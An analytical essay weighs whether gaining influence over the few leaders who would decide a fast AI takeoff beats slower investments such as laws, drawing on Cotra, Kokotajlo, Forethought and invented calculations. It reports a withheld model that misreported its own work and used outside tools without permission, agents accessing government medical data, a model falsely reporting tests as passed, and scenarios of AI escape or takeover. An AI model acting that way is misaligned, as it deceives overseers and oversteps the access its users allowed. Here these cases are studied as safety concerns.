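# Influence over the few deciding actors as a lasting investment before a fast AI takeoff

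## A short, concentrated AI transition and the people who would decide it

Some people expect very capable AI to arrive soon and then improve very fast. They conclude that little of what anyone builds today will still matter during the transition, except influence over the handful of people then in control. Laws take years to pass, and research programmes take years to produce results. But a job close to the head of an AI company, or a plan that a national security adviser has already read, might matter when those people make their decisions. The idea circulates mainly among researchers, funders and career advisers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and much of the criticism comes from the same circles.

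In this scenario, an AI company finds that its systems can do nearly all the work of its research staff, from proposing experiments to writing and running the code and judging the results. Thousands of copies work around the clock, and each month they make as much progress as used to take a year. Perhaps a dozen people know how fast things are moving. Within months, they have to choose whether to continue, pause, share the system with rivals or a government, or hand more of the work, including the checking, to the AI. Preparations made elsewhere matter only to the extent that they influence what these people decide.

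### Two invented calendars

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is now used too loosely to support an argument, and it is easier for a company to claim. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

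Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, once it has reached that level. People often run these together, but they can come apart completely:

- **Short timeline, slow takeoff.** AI matches human AI researchers in January 2029. It then improves steadily, with many setbacks, and is far beyond them by January 2039.
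- **Long timeline, fast takeoff.** AI remains a useful but limited tool for almost two decades. It matches human AI researchers in March 2045 and is far beyond them by November 2045.

On the 2029 calendar, there are about two years to prepare and then ten years to react. Two American presidential elections fall within the takeoff, legislatures have time to pass laws and correct them, and a chief executive whose trust someone won in 2028 may retire long before it ends. On the 2045 calendar, there are eighteen years to build institutions, but no time to build anything once the takeoff starts. The decisions will be made by whoever holds the important posts in March 2045, and nobody can name those people today. Influence looks most attractive when a short timeline coincides with a fast takeoff, because the people who will decide are then probably already in those posts or close to them.

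In actual forecasts, too, a later arrival date for advanced AI can go with a faster transition. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Cotra described a panel of technologists and investors whose moderator asked whether AI able to do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists raised their hands, but Cotra did not. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. Cotra had longer timelines than most of the panel but expected much more abrupt change afterwards, with perhaps twelve months, by default, between automated AI research and a superintelligence that nobody could control.

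Still, many people expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff, often because they believe that today's methods, with more computing power and better training, are nearly enough to automate AI research. If they are right, automated researchers will arrive soon, and companies can immediately use them to improve the methods that produced them. A short timeline also gives governments less time to set up ways to slow AI development.

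The link is loose, though. A long wait gives the world time to build more chips, so if automated researchers arrive in 2045, the world could run far more copies of them, which would tend to make takeoff faster. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a slower takeoff means AI transforms the economy *sooner*, because weaker systems would have large effects before the strongest ones exist.

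A takeoff can also be too fast for influence over people to be of much use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), reserved the word "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave those people no time to meet. Cotra concedes a similar limit to her own proposals, since people probably would not notice until too late if AI became wildly superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold. The argument for influence works only if the takeoff lasts perhaps six months to two years, which is too short for most new laws but long enough for a series of meetings.

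Concentration is how few people or organizations hold power over the outcome during the transition. It can differ between the industry and the companies within it. For example, five companies might compete at the frontier while three or four people inside each make every important decision. In the interview, Cotra recounts an extreme case from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The leading company is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems to itself and sells products only slightly better than its competitors'.

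Persistence is the degree to which something built now still has an effect during and after the transition. A paper on controlling today's models may have little persistence if AI systems could later redo the work in an afternoon. A warehouse of protective masks has a lot, and Cotra names stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as things that inherently take a long time to prepare and that early AI might be poor at producing quickly. Money also lasts. Influence over people is one of several candidates for a lasting investment, and its persistence depends on whether those people still hold their positions.

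### Who counts as a deciding actor

A deciding actor is a person or body whose choice during the transition would change the outcome, and whom nobody could easily overrule. A junior engineer who resigns is not a deciding actor, because nobody can overrule the resignation but it doesn't change the outcome. A head of safety might change the outcome by stopping a training run, but is not a deciding actor if the chief executive can easily reverse the order. A deciding actor can still have almost no discretion, meaning room to choose differently, because of constraints from competitors, investors, the law and rivals abroad.

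The chief executive of a leading company usually has the final say there, but stopping one company does not stop the others. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on. If rivals are a few weeks behind, a chief executive who pauses mainly changes which company reaches takeoff first. With a year's lead, a pause could allow most of a year of safety work. A chief executive is therefore one of the deciding actors when the company's lead is long or its rivals would also pause.

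A board formally outranks the chief executive, whom it can dismiss, but it meets rarely and learns about the company largely from the chief executive. Staff and investors may also be able to force it to reinstate a chief executive it has dismissed. A board is therefore a deciding actor only if its decisions hold and it learns about issues in time to decide them.

An American president can exert power over every AI company in the country at once, which no chief executive can do. But an order to stop works only if somebody can carry it out. The "AI Kill Switch Act", a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A president also has to learn about a takeoff early enough to act. One who finds out in the ninth month of a twelve-month takeoff would still have most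 of the formal power but few choices left. Cotra doubts that a government body of ten or even fifty people could interpret the warning signs quickly and confidently enough for others to listen.

Security agencies do not clearly fit the definition of a deciding actor. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model on 3 September 2026, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted. Refusing to use a model can hurt the company that makes it, but does not by itself determine whether the company trains the next one. An agency would become a deciding actor if the government took over a project on security grounds, or if the president had to rely on that agency alone to know what was happening.

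A chip supplier seems powerful but probably wouldn't be a deciding actor in a fast takeoff. Companies would begin the takeoff with the chips already in their data centers, and a supplier couldn't take those away by refusing next year's order. Cotra, following Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, separates the feedback loop in software (AI writing better AI) from the loops that run through chip factories and raw materials, and expects the factory loops to close later. In a ten-year takeoff, the supplier's choice would matter far more, although a government could still overrule it through export law. In a takeoff of months, a data center operator comes closer to being a deciding actor because they can switch machines off.

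A research team can be a deciding actor even if no single member is one. If the forty people who understand a crucial training run all refused to continue, no company could replace them within a week. This leverage shrinks as AI does more of the work. Cotra would like companies to report what fraction of their internal code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. If that fraction approached 100 percent, a walkout by the engineers might hardly slow the company down.

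The hardest actor to classify is an AI system to which people have delegated decisions. Cotra argues that a really fast takeoff requires AI to do most of the management, approval and review as well, because humans doing that work would limit its speed. Suppose a company lets a system approve its experiments. As long as staff can see the approvals and reverse them in time, the staff are still deciding. If nobody checks the approvals, or if checking takes longer than an experiment takes to have its effect, the system itself meets the definition of a deciding actor, whether or not anyone intended that. Influence over people then has to come earlier, when they choose what to delegate.

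### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A small version of the delegation problem lay behind a decision OpenAI made in 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". By the company's account, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

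Jain gave more detail in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. Zeff (2026) reported there, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

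Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it "would not release" the model. These accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI gave up this version and turned to improving the safety of later, more capable versions of GPT-6, which it intended to build on the same base model.

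OpenAI clearly had some discretion here, and using it hurt the company. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It is much less clear whether the choice changed anything beyond a release schedule. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own rules. Given suitable tools and access, that model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI applied its own standards in both cases, releasing one worrying model because it judged that stronger protections made the release acceptable, and holding back the other.

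Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, agrees with the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. Part of the objection is that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly gained access to outside organizations, and that the company had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The larger part would apply to any company. Having the best model on the market is profitable, a rival may exploit any delay, and the firms further behind (Jackson names Google, SpaceXAI and Meta) have strong reasons to dismiss safety concerns. Jackson wants a legal framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

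People who favour inside influence can accept nearly all of this. Until such a framework exists, the company decides, and in this case it acted on a concern raised by researchers on the inside. That supports their view only modestly, since the stakes were a single product launch and the account of the reasons is the company's own. But Jackson does challenge the habit of treating the arrangement as fixed. If a government could take the decision away from OpenAI within a year or two, effort spent getting closer to OpenAI's leaders might have gone into making that happen. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time is left before the decisions that matter.

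### "Crunch time"

In "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it was too early to know which measures would help, so he recommended ones that would be useful under many possible discoveries. One was to build a capable support base of people and donors who take the long-term future seriously and can move their resources to new priorities as these become clear. He also wanted the AI field and its leading projects to be good at taking in new considerations and acting on them, since an important insight is of little use if it changes nobody's behavior.

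Cotra uses "crunch time" more narrowly in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She means the period after AI has automated AI research and before it has become uncontrollably powerful. She proposes using that period to redirect AI labour from making AI more capable to protective work: aligning the next generation of systems, patching software, defending against pandemics, and helping people negotiate and reason together. Such a short period favours quick work over projects with long lead times. It might even favour a philanthropic fund that holds back billions of dollars and then spends them very fast on computing power.

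Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their safety plans. Wilbin (2026) notes in the summary of the episode *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* that none of them has committed to a figure for how much AI labour it would redirect. Without a figure, whoever runs each company at the time would decide how much to redirect, under pressure from competitors.

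Neither Bostrom nor Cotra concludes from this that people should build influence over a few leaders. Cotra leans the other way on one important point, because she wants evidence of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) to be public. She compares the alarm she has in mind to the weeks of open argument after Joe Biden's 2024 debate performance, which ended with his leaving the presidential race. She thinks a small group with formal authority would have found it very hard to bring that about. The case for influence relies on the same preference for flexible assets over slow projects, along with a separate claim that access to the right people is the most flexible asset.

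The investment takes three forms: positions, trust and prepared plans. Positions are jobs, board seats and government posts that let a person take part in the decision or control what the deciders see. Trust is a relationship, formed before the crisis, that leads a decider to call a particular person and believe what they say. A prepared plan is a course of action, written before the crisis, that a decider could adopt within days. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is an ambitious attempt at one. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal for roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

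## The argument premise by premise

The case for investing in influence over a few leaders rests on six premises:

1. The transition will be too short for slow investments to pay off.
2. Few actors will control it.
3. Those actors will have discretion.
4. Outsiders can identify them now, and they will still be in place when it matters.
5. Influence gained now will last until then and hold under pressure.
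6. Other assets will last less well.

Nobody has to be certain of any one premise, but influence achieves much only if the first five are all true. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five being true would be about a third. They probably aren't independent, which helps the argument a little, since a faster transition tends to leave fewer people in charge. The last premise compares influence with other uses of effort, so someone could accept the first five and still choose to work on passing a law.

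### Too short for slow work

This premise needs both a short timeline and a fast takeoff, because slow work can produce results before the transition as well as during it. Suppose a law takes four years to go from first draft to working enforcement, and drafting starts in 2027. The law comes too late if AI automates AI research in 2028, but if that happens in 2035, the law will have been in force for four years.

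Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people. If the date is the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and rapid improvement follows, mainly from better software. Most industries and governments have made only limited use of AI by then, no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists, and funders who care about safety probably can't spend most of their money usefully in time. If the date is 2035, the leader is still probably American, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and China has a substantial chance of leading. If it is 2045, Taylor and MacAskill rate the United States and China about equally likely to lead.

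Taylor and MacAskill also expect takeoff to be slower the later it starts. If improvements are hard to find, takeoff starts later and then proceeds more slowly. An early takeoff would also run mostly on software, the fastest of the feedback loops, while a later one would depend more on chip production. But a later takeoff would start with more chips, which would tend to speed it up, so this is far from settled. If they are right, the premise is close to true for a takeoff starting in 2027 and mostly false for one starting in 2045.

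The best reason to doubt it even for 2027 is that the world may change more slowly than the technology. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make the drug work reliably, find the energy and equipment to produce it, and get it past regulators and into hospitals. On this view, the transition is many separate events spread over years and countries, and slow work keeps its value in most of them. Confident predictions of sudden transformation have failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilization back in barbarism, or a single government holding all the major weapons of war. None of that happened, and treaties, diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter.

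People who favour influence can grant nearly all of this. Their argument requires only that the decisions about how to build and control the AI be made in a short period. Hospitals might take twenty years to change while a company decides in eight months whether its AI may review its own successors. This reply works if nobody can undo what happens in those eight months. If a government can still inspect the company two years later and make it reverse course, then slow work on inspection is still useful. Much of the apparent disagreement about speed is therefore about whether early mistakes can be reversed.

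### Few actors, with room to choose

Frontier AI is expensive and increasingly secret, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most prominent of the few organizations seriously trying to build AI that matches people in all areas. A software-driven takeoff would probably widen the gaps between them and everyone else, because a company whose AI does the research improves faster than one whose AI only helps. MacAskill puts the chance that some country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower every rival, at 90 percent if AI research is automated by 2027, 75 percent for 2035 and 60 percent for 2045. Taylor's estimates are closer to the premise because they concern a small group rather than a whole country. Assuming the United States holds such a lead, Taylor puts the risk that a small group there uses AI to seize power at roughly 22 percent, 10 percent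 and 7 percent for the same dates.

One objection to this premise is that methods spread. OpenAI introduced a model in late 2024 that reasoned at length before answering, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had replicated the approach more cheaply and published much of its method. If five companies and two governments are all within a few months of each other, a hundred people might matter instead of a dozen, and a rival could make any one person's choice irrelevant.

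A gap that looks small today could become large during a fast takeoff. If each month of automated research produces what used to take a year, a three-month lead is worth three years of ordinary progress. This assumes that competitors can't steal the leading system and that their own research doesn't speed up at nearly the same time. The premise is therefore quite plausible if takeoff is sudden and the leading system is well guarded, but weak if all the developers speed up together.

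Discretion depends on much the same thing. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model shows that a leading company can accept a commercial cost on safety grounds. But the pressure on leaders is strong, and they complain about it themselves. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. Hassabis worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. Few people in the industry have more formal authority, and here one of them is asking somebody else to change the incentives. (Leaders also have an interest in describing themselves as constrained, since it excuses things they might have done anyway.)

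The best answer to the objection is that some choices would delay a company much less than others. A company that stopped for six months could lose its lead. Telling the government about a takeoff in the first month instead of the fourth, letting the safety team see every test result, or refusing to let a model approve its own experiments might delay it by days. A chief executive who can't stop for six months may still be well able to do these things. Influence is therefore a more realistic bet for people who want changes that cause little delay in how a company runs the transition than for people who want the company to give up winning.

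### Naming the right people in advance

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked readers of online forums in November 2020 whether someone like him had more influence if timelines were short or long. He suggested that AI safety might be more neglected on short timelines, so his own work would count for more (kokotajlod, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, 2020).

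In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo added a consideration that amounts to the fourth premise. He thought he had a good idea which projects would build transformative AI if it came soon, and he said that people who shared some of his concerns already worked there. Another participant doubted this and suggested that a team at Facebook or Amazon might build it instead, or one at a trading firm with a large budget and no wish to publish. Kokotajlo answered with a forecast that he described as off the top of his head. If somebody built transformative AI within the next seven years, he gave a 40 percent chance that it would be OpenAI, 20 percent that it would be DeepMind and 40 percent that it would be anyone else.

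Nobody can score that forecast yet, because it applies only if transformative AI arrives by November 2027, and AI has not yet had an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. But it has been a good guess about who would lead, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both still at the frontier six years later. The doubter was partly right about trading firms, since the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded DeepSeek, which has come close to the leaders.

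The main omission is Anthropic, which did not exist in November 2020 and so falls under the 40 percent for everyone else. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, so somebody who had befriended both researchers who left and researchers who stayed would have ended up with access to two leading companies instead of one. I think this is better evidence for the lasting value of relationships than of job titles, although it also means that a company in the "everyone else" group can become a front-runner within a few years.

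Predicting how the leading companies will rank is harder than predicting which companies will lead. In a discussion transcribed in the newsletter A Letter a Day, the moderator recalled that a year earlier, just after DeepSeek's breakthrough, people still thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI. By the time of the discussion, OpenAI had declared a "code red", and the moderator thought the race looked quite different. Someone who spent that year getting close to the leaders of one company might have picked the wrong company.

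For governments, the main problem is that the officials influenced now may leave office before transformative AI arrives. A more recent forecast by Kokotajlo implies a 28 percent chance that it arrives in the American presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for any later date. So even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gives better than two-to-one odds that it will not arrive in this term. Company leaders have no fixed term, but they can also lose their posts, die or change their minds.

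Knowing people at three companies, as well as officials whose careers outlast a president, makes it more likely that one relationship turns out to be the right one. It also leaves less time for each, and a leader in a crisis may listen only to the two or three people they know best. Forethought expects the problem to get worse with time, because people who worry about AI safety are unusually close to the leading companies today and would probably find it harder to reach the deciders in a government project or in China, even with years to build political connections. Kokotajlo made nearly the same point in 2020, when he called the position of OpenAI and DeepMind an anomaly and expected control to return to giant technology companies, governments and their prestigious academic advisers. In the six years since, that shift has been slower than he expected.

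### Ideas passed along a chain

In Kokotajlo's 2020 model of influence, a person tells somebody an idea, and it travels along a chain of people until it reaches someone important, such as a person who is building the AI or deciding whether to deploy it. The idea's chance of arriving depends on how many people stand in between, how strong the links are, and how much competition there is for attention. Kokotajlo's own chains into the American AI industry were short and strong (a former boss shared a house with a top OpenAI researcher), and his ideas were already in English. He concluded that he was orders of magnitude more likely to have a good effect in the United States than in China. But he expected the advantage to shrink as the important people became fewer and more distant, and as more poseurs competed for their attention.

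An example with invented numbers shows why he could say "orders of magnitude". If two people stand between an idea and a decider, and each passes it on half the time, it reaches the decider one time in four. With five people who each pass it on a fifth of the time, it gets through about once in three thousand attempts. Small differences in distance and trust multiply, which is why people who accept the model care so much about working close to the deciders.

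Another participant thought the model was too optimistic, arguing that one person's influence is tiny compared with that of a whole national industry, so it could rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to which country leads. National income is similarly a poor guide to what one person will earn. Kokotajlo replied that he only needed to compare his influence in one country with his influence in the other. That seems right for the comparison itself, but it doesn't settle whether the effort is worthwhile at all, because his influence could be a thousand times greater in one country and still be almost nothing.

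The model also leaves out what happens after a leader hears the idea. A chief executive who has heard the same warning from ten people learns little from an eleventh, and one who hears it for the first time may agree but still do nothing because a competitor is about to launch. The premise requires influence to hold under that kind of pressure. Friendly meetings are poor evidence that it will, since a leader gives up nothing by agreeing in one.

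Kokotajlo later tried the short chain himself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024. He then resigned and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking about $2 million in equity, which he eventually kept. Fortune (2024) reported a wider exodus of AGI safety researchers from OpenAI.

He then published *AI 2027*. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, notes that over a million people read it in the first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. This fits the chain model awkwardly, because the document was public and reached Vance without a personal contact passing it on. His next large project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was also public, and he explained it on a Lawfare podcast.

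Kokotajlo, who described the chain most clearly in 2020, seems to have had his greatest reach after he left OpenAI. But one career is limited evidence, and his two years there probably gave him knowledge and credibility that made people want to read the scenario, so the inside job may have been a necessary first step. Reading the scenario also doesn't mean acting on it.

Defenders of the premise can reply that influence doesn't have to remain a personal relationship, which is a better argument than pointing to any individual. In a year of being trusted, an adviser can get a rule written down, a colleague hired or a plan approved, and these might survive the adviser's departure. But the lasting asset is then the rule or the plan, not the relationship.

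### What else would last

If the transition is close, most of the usual investments do badly. Outreach to students and support for politicians in their first minor office pay off when those people reach important posts, so Forethought thinks both are much more useful if automated AI research arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Even a fund with tens of billions of dollars might not find enough good projects or trained people to spend the money on within a year.

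Over longer periods the comparison changes. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and who do much of the work on AI safety) has historically grown 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued, eight extra years would multiply its resources by two to six. Eighteen extra years would multiply them by roughly 5 to 55, a range wide enough to show how uncertain the projection is. Movements can also shrink or drift from their original values. But a relationship with one chief executive doesn't compound like this, and in most cases it weakens over time.

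A law may be the strongest rival to personal influence as a lasting investment. It binds the next chief executive as well as the present one, and it doesn't depend on its author taking part in the decision or on anyone's goodwill. Its weakness in a fast takeoff is enforcement. An agency that needs five months to notice a violation and a year to win in court can't do much about a transition that lasts nine months. A company might also break the law knowingly if its leaders expected to be too powerful to punish by the time a judge ruled. Whether a law lasts therefore depends partly on whether an official has the power to act within days.

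A more general objection to the claim that other assets won't last is that an upheaval large enough to make them obsolete would also void many plans about AI. Critics raise this objection against people who tell others to drop their work on global health, farm animals or nuclear risk, often on the grounds that AI will change the world too much for current plans to stay relevant. A friendship with the head of a company loses most of its value if the government takes over the project, and a detailed safety plan for current training methods loses its value if the methods change. It is not obvious why the future would be too unpredictable for a campaign about farm animals but predictable enough for a campaign to befriend a company's vice president of research.

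I think this objection succeeds against many concrete AI plans but only partly against influence. An adviser can change their advice once it is clear what has happened, while a statute stays the same until someone amends it. That flexibility is the main reason to expect influence to survive an upheaval that other investments would not. But access is of little use if the adviser doesn't know what to recommend, so anyone who invests in it depends on other people having done the slower work of figuring out what the right decision would be.

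### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

The argument for influence therefore looks strongest if AI arrives soon, and people often add that we should plan for this case anyway, because one person can make more difference in it. Delaney gives two of the usual reasons in *What timelines to act on*. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety, so each of them contributes more. It is also easier to act well in a world that still resembles the present one.

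Taylor and MacAskill think this is incomplete. They use "leverage" to mean how much good an effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, and *V* how good the future would be, on average, if humanity avoids one. The future is then worth *P* × *V*, and there are two ways to raise it:

- takeover impact = (increase in *P*) × *V*
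- trajectory impact = *P* × (increase in *V*)

Work on stopping AI systems from seizing power aims at takeover impact, while work on stopping *people* from using AI to seize power, or on helping societies reason well, aims at trajectory impact. Saving a future is worth more if that future is better, so *V* matters as well as *P*, and *V* may differ from one date to another. The usual argument for short timelines is based only on how much someone can increase *P*.

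To estimate *V*, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that four things have to go right to get there. They guessed the chance of each separately, and Taylor's figure comes first in each pair. Each chance is conditional on everything in the rows above having gone right.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people *don't* end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
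| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting *V* | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Dividing the 2035 result by the 2027 result gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. This is where Forethought gets its estimate that the future is worth about 30 to 50 percent more on medium timelines than on short ones. Long timelines come out worse than medium ones, mainly because authoritarian governments, China's above all, are likelier to lead by then. (Taylor's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would make the medium future about 75 percent better than the long one instead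 of 93 percent. The comparison with 2027 is unaffected.)

Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that these numbers are judgements. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked short timelines first with a slightly different model or on another day. One puts the probability that power will go to people with good enough values at 57 percent, and the other puts it at 16 percent. Their ratios are still fairly close, but this agreement provides little independent confirmation because they are colleagues working on the same model. The lasting contribution of their work is the reminder to include *V* in the comparison.

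The practical advice depends on what a person can contribute and what they want to improve. At the top of Forethought's range, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by more than 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this test, because a short timeline would leave the field short of skilled people. Funders probably don't meet it, since money is hard to spend quickly and might buy far more later, perhaps including research by AIs that people can safely control. So they advise direct workers to focus on shorter timelines and funders on scenarios closer to 2035. For anyone aiming to improve *V*, they tentatively recommend long timelines such as 2045.

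This supports the argument for influence in the case of people who already work near the deciders, because they are the sort of direct workers who should concentrate on short timelines. The case is weaker for a funder who pays to place new people there. But this also weakens the argument, because the main thing that lowers *V* in 2027 is extreme concentration of power. When a few people decide everything, knowing them is most valuable, but success also leads to a worse future.

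### A calculation with invented numbers

The following example combines the premises, using invented numbers. Someone is choosing whether to spend several years on influence or on a law. Each figure is the amount by which the effort would raise the chance of a good outcome.

In a fast, concentrated transition, influence has to pass three tests. There is a 0.4 chance that the person it reaches turns out to be a deciding actor, a 0.5 chance that the relationship still holds by then, and a 0.05 chance that it changes the decisive choice:

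0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01

In any other kind of transition, influence over that person yields only 0.001. The law yields 0.002 in the fast, concentrated case, where enforcement comes late, and 0.006 otherwise.

If *p* is the probability of the fast, concentrated case, influence is worth 0.01*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) and the law is worth 0.002*p* + 0.006(1 − *p*). Influence is worth 0.008 more than the law in that case and 0.005 less otherwise, so it is the better investment only if *p* is above 5/13, or about 38 percent. For example, the law is worth more at 30 percent (0.0048 compared with 0.0037), while influence is worth more at 50 percent (0.0055 compared with 0.004).

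That threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because *p* is the probability that a takeoff is both fast and concentrated. Suppose someone thinks a fast takeoff is 60 percent likely and that, if it happens, it has a 60 percent chance of being concentrated. This person finds each step of the argument more likely than not, but their *p* is only 36 percent, and the law is still narrowly the better choice.

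The answer is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Halving the chance of changing the choice, from 0.05 to 0.025, raises the threshold to about 63 percent. Halving either of the other two factors does the same, since the three are multiplied together. If two of the three are halved, influence is the better investment only above about 91 percent. The 0.5 for the relationship may already be generous, since if one relationship in five lapses each year, about half are left after three years.

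The example so far assumes that influence always changes choices for the better. If one changed choice in five makes things worse, by as much as each of the others improves them, the net effect in the fast case falls from 0.01 to 0.006 and the threshold rises to about 56 percent.

Forethought's estimate can go into the same calculation if we roughly assume that the fast, concentrated case resembles its 2027 scenario and the other case resembles its 2035 scenario. If a good outcome in the slower case is worth 30 to 50 percent more than one in the fast case, the original threshold rises from 38 percent to between 45 and 48 percent.

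## Jobs inside AI companies

Many people who accept the case for influence can get a job at an AI company, though few can befriend a chief executive. Some of the ways an employee might change what the company does don't require anyone powerful to listen.

### How an employee could change a decision

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists stronger models, more computing power ("compute") and more information among the advantages of working inside one. An engineer at such a company might read the records of an unreleased model and see that it often reports tests as passed when it never ran them. Nobody outside the company could notice this, because nobody outside has the model. To find out whether it is a quirk or a pattern, the engineer would have to run the model thousands of times, which takes a lot of compute.

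Without being asked, the engineer might then write a program that flags false reports. If colleagues find it useful, the company has changed its practice without any leader deciding anything. Delaying a launch is harder, because the engineer has to persuade a manager, who has to persuade a vice president, who may have promised the launch to somebody else.

Even so, this route is shorter than the one from outside. An outsider's research affects a model only if the people who build it read the work, find it good enough to change their plans, and then use it. Inside, convincing the rest of the company is part of a manager's job, as a researcher about to join a safety team points out in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, though the researcher warns that managers don't always succeed. This is Kokotajlo's chain of people, with somebody paid to pass the message on. OpenAI's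 decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have started this way.

Employees can also shape the values that a company trains into its model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after nearly seven years, to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. Part of that work is the "model spec", which describes how the company wants the model to behave. If AI systems come to review experiments and train their successors, this document could guide thousands of choices that no person has time to make, even after the people who wrote it have left.

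In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith raises the main objection to this work, which is that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that disobey their spec. Anyone can write "do not take over the world" in a spec, and the hard part is building a model that obeys. He replies that an obedient model could still do terrible damage if its instructions were subtly wrong, like King Midas's wish, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear. The content of a spec also matters for other dangers, such as a person using AI to seize power. These are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but it is harder to know how much one more author changes what the company writes.

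### Ten people in a careless company

Carlsmith was joining a company that wanted his help. In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considered the opposite case in *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025). He first describes a cautious developer that wants less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, but he doubts that competition will allow so much caution. He expects developers to be in a great hurry, and some of them to be unreasonable as well. His scenario is set at an unreasonable developer, whose leaders talk about AI risk in general terms. Ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own models are working against it, but the leaders don't.

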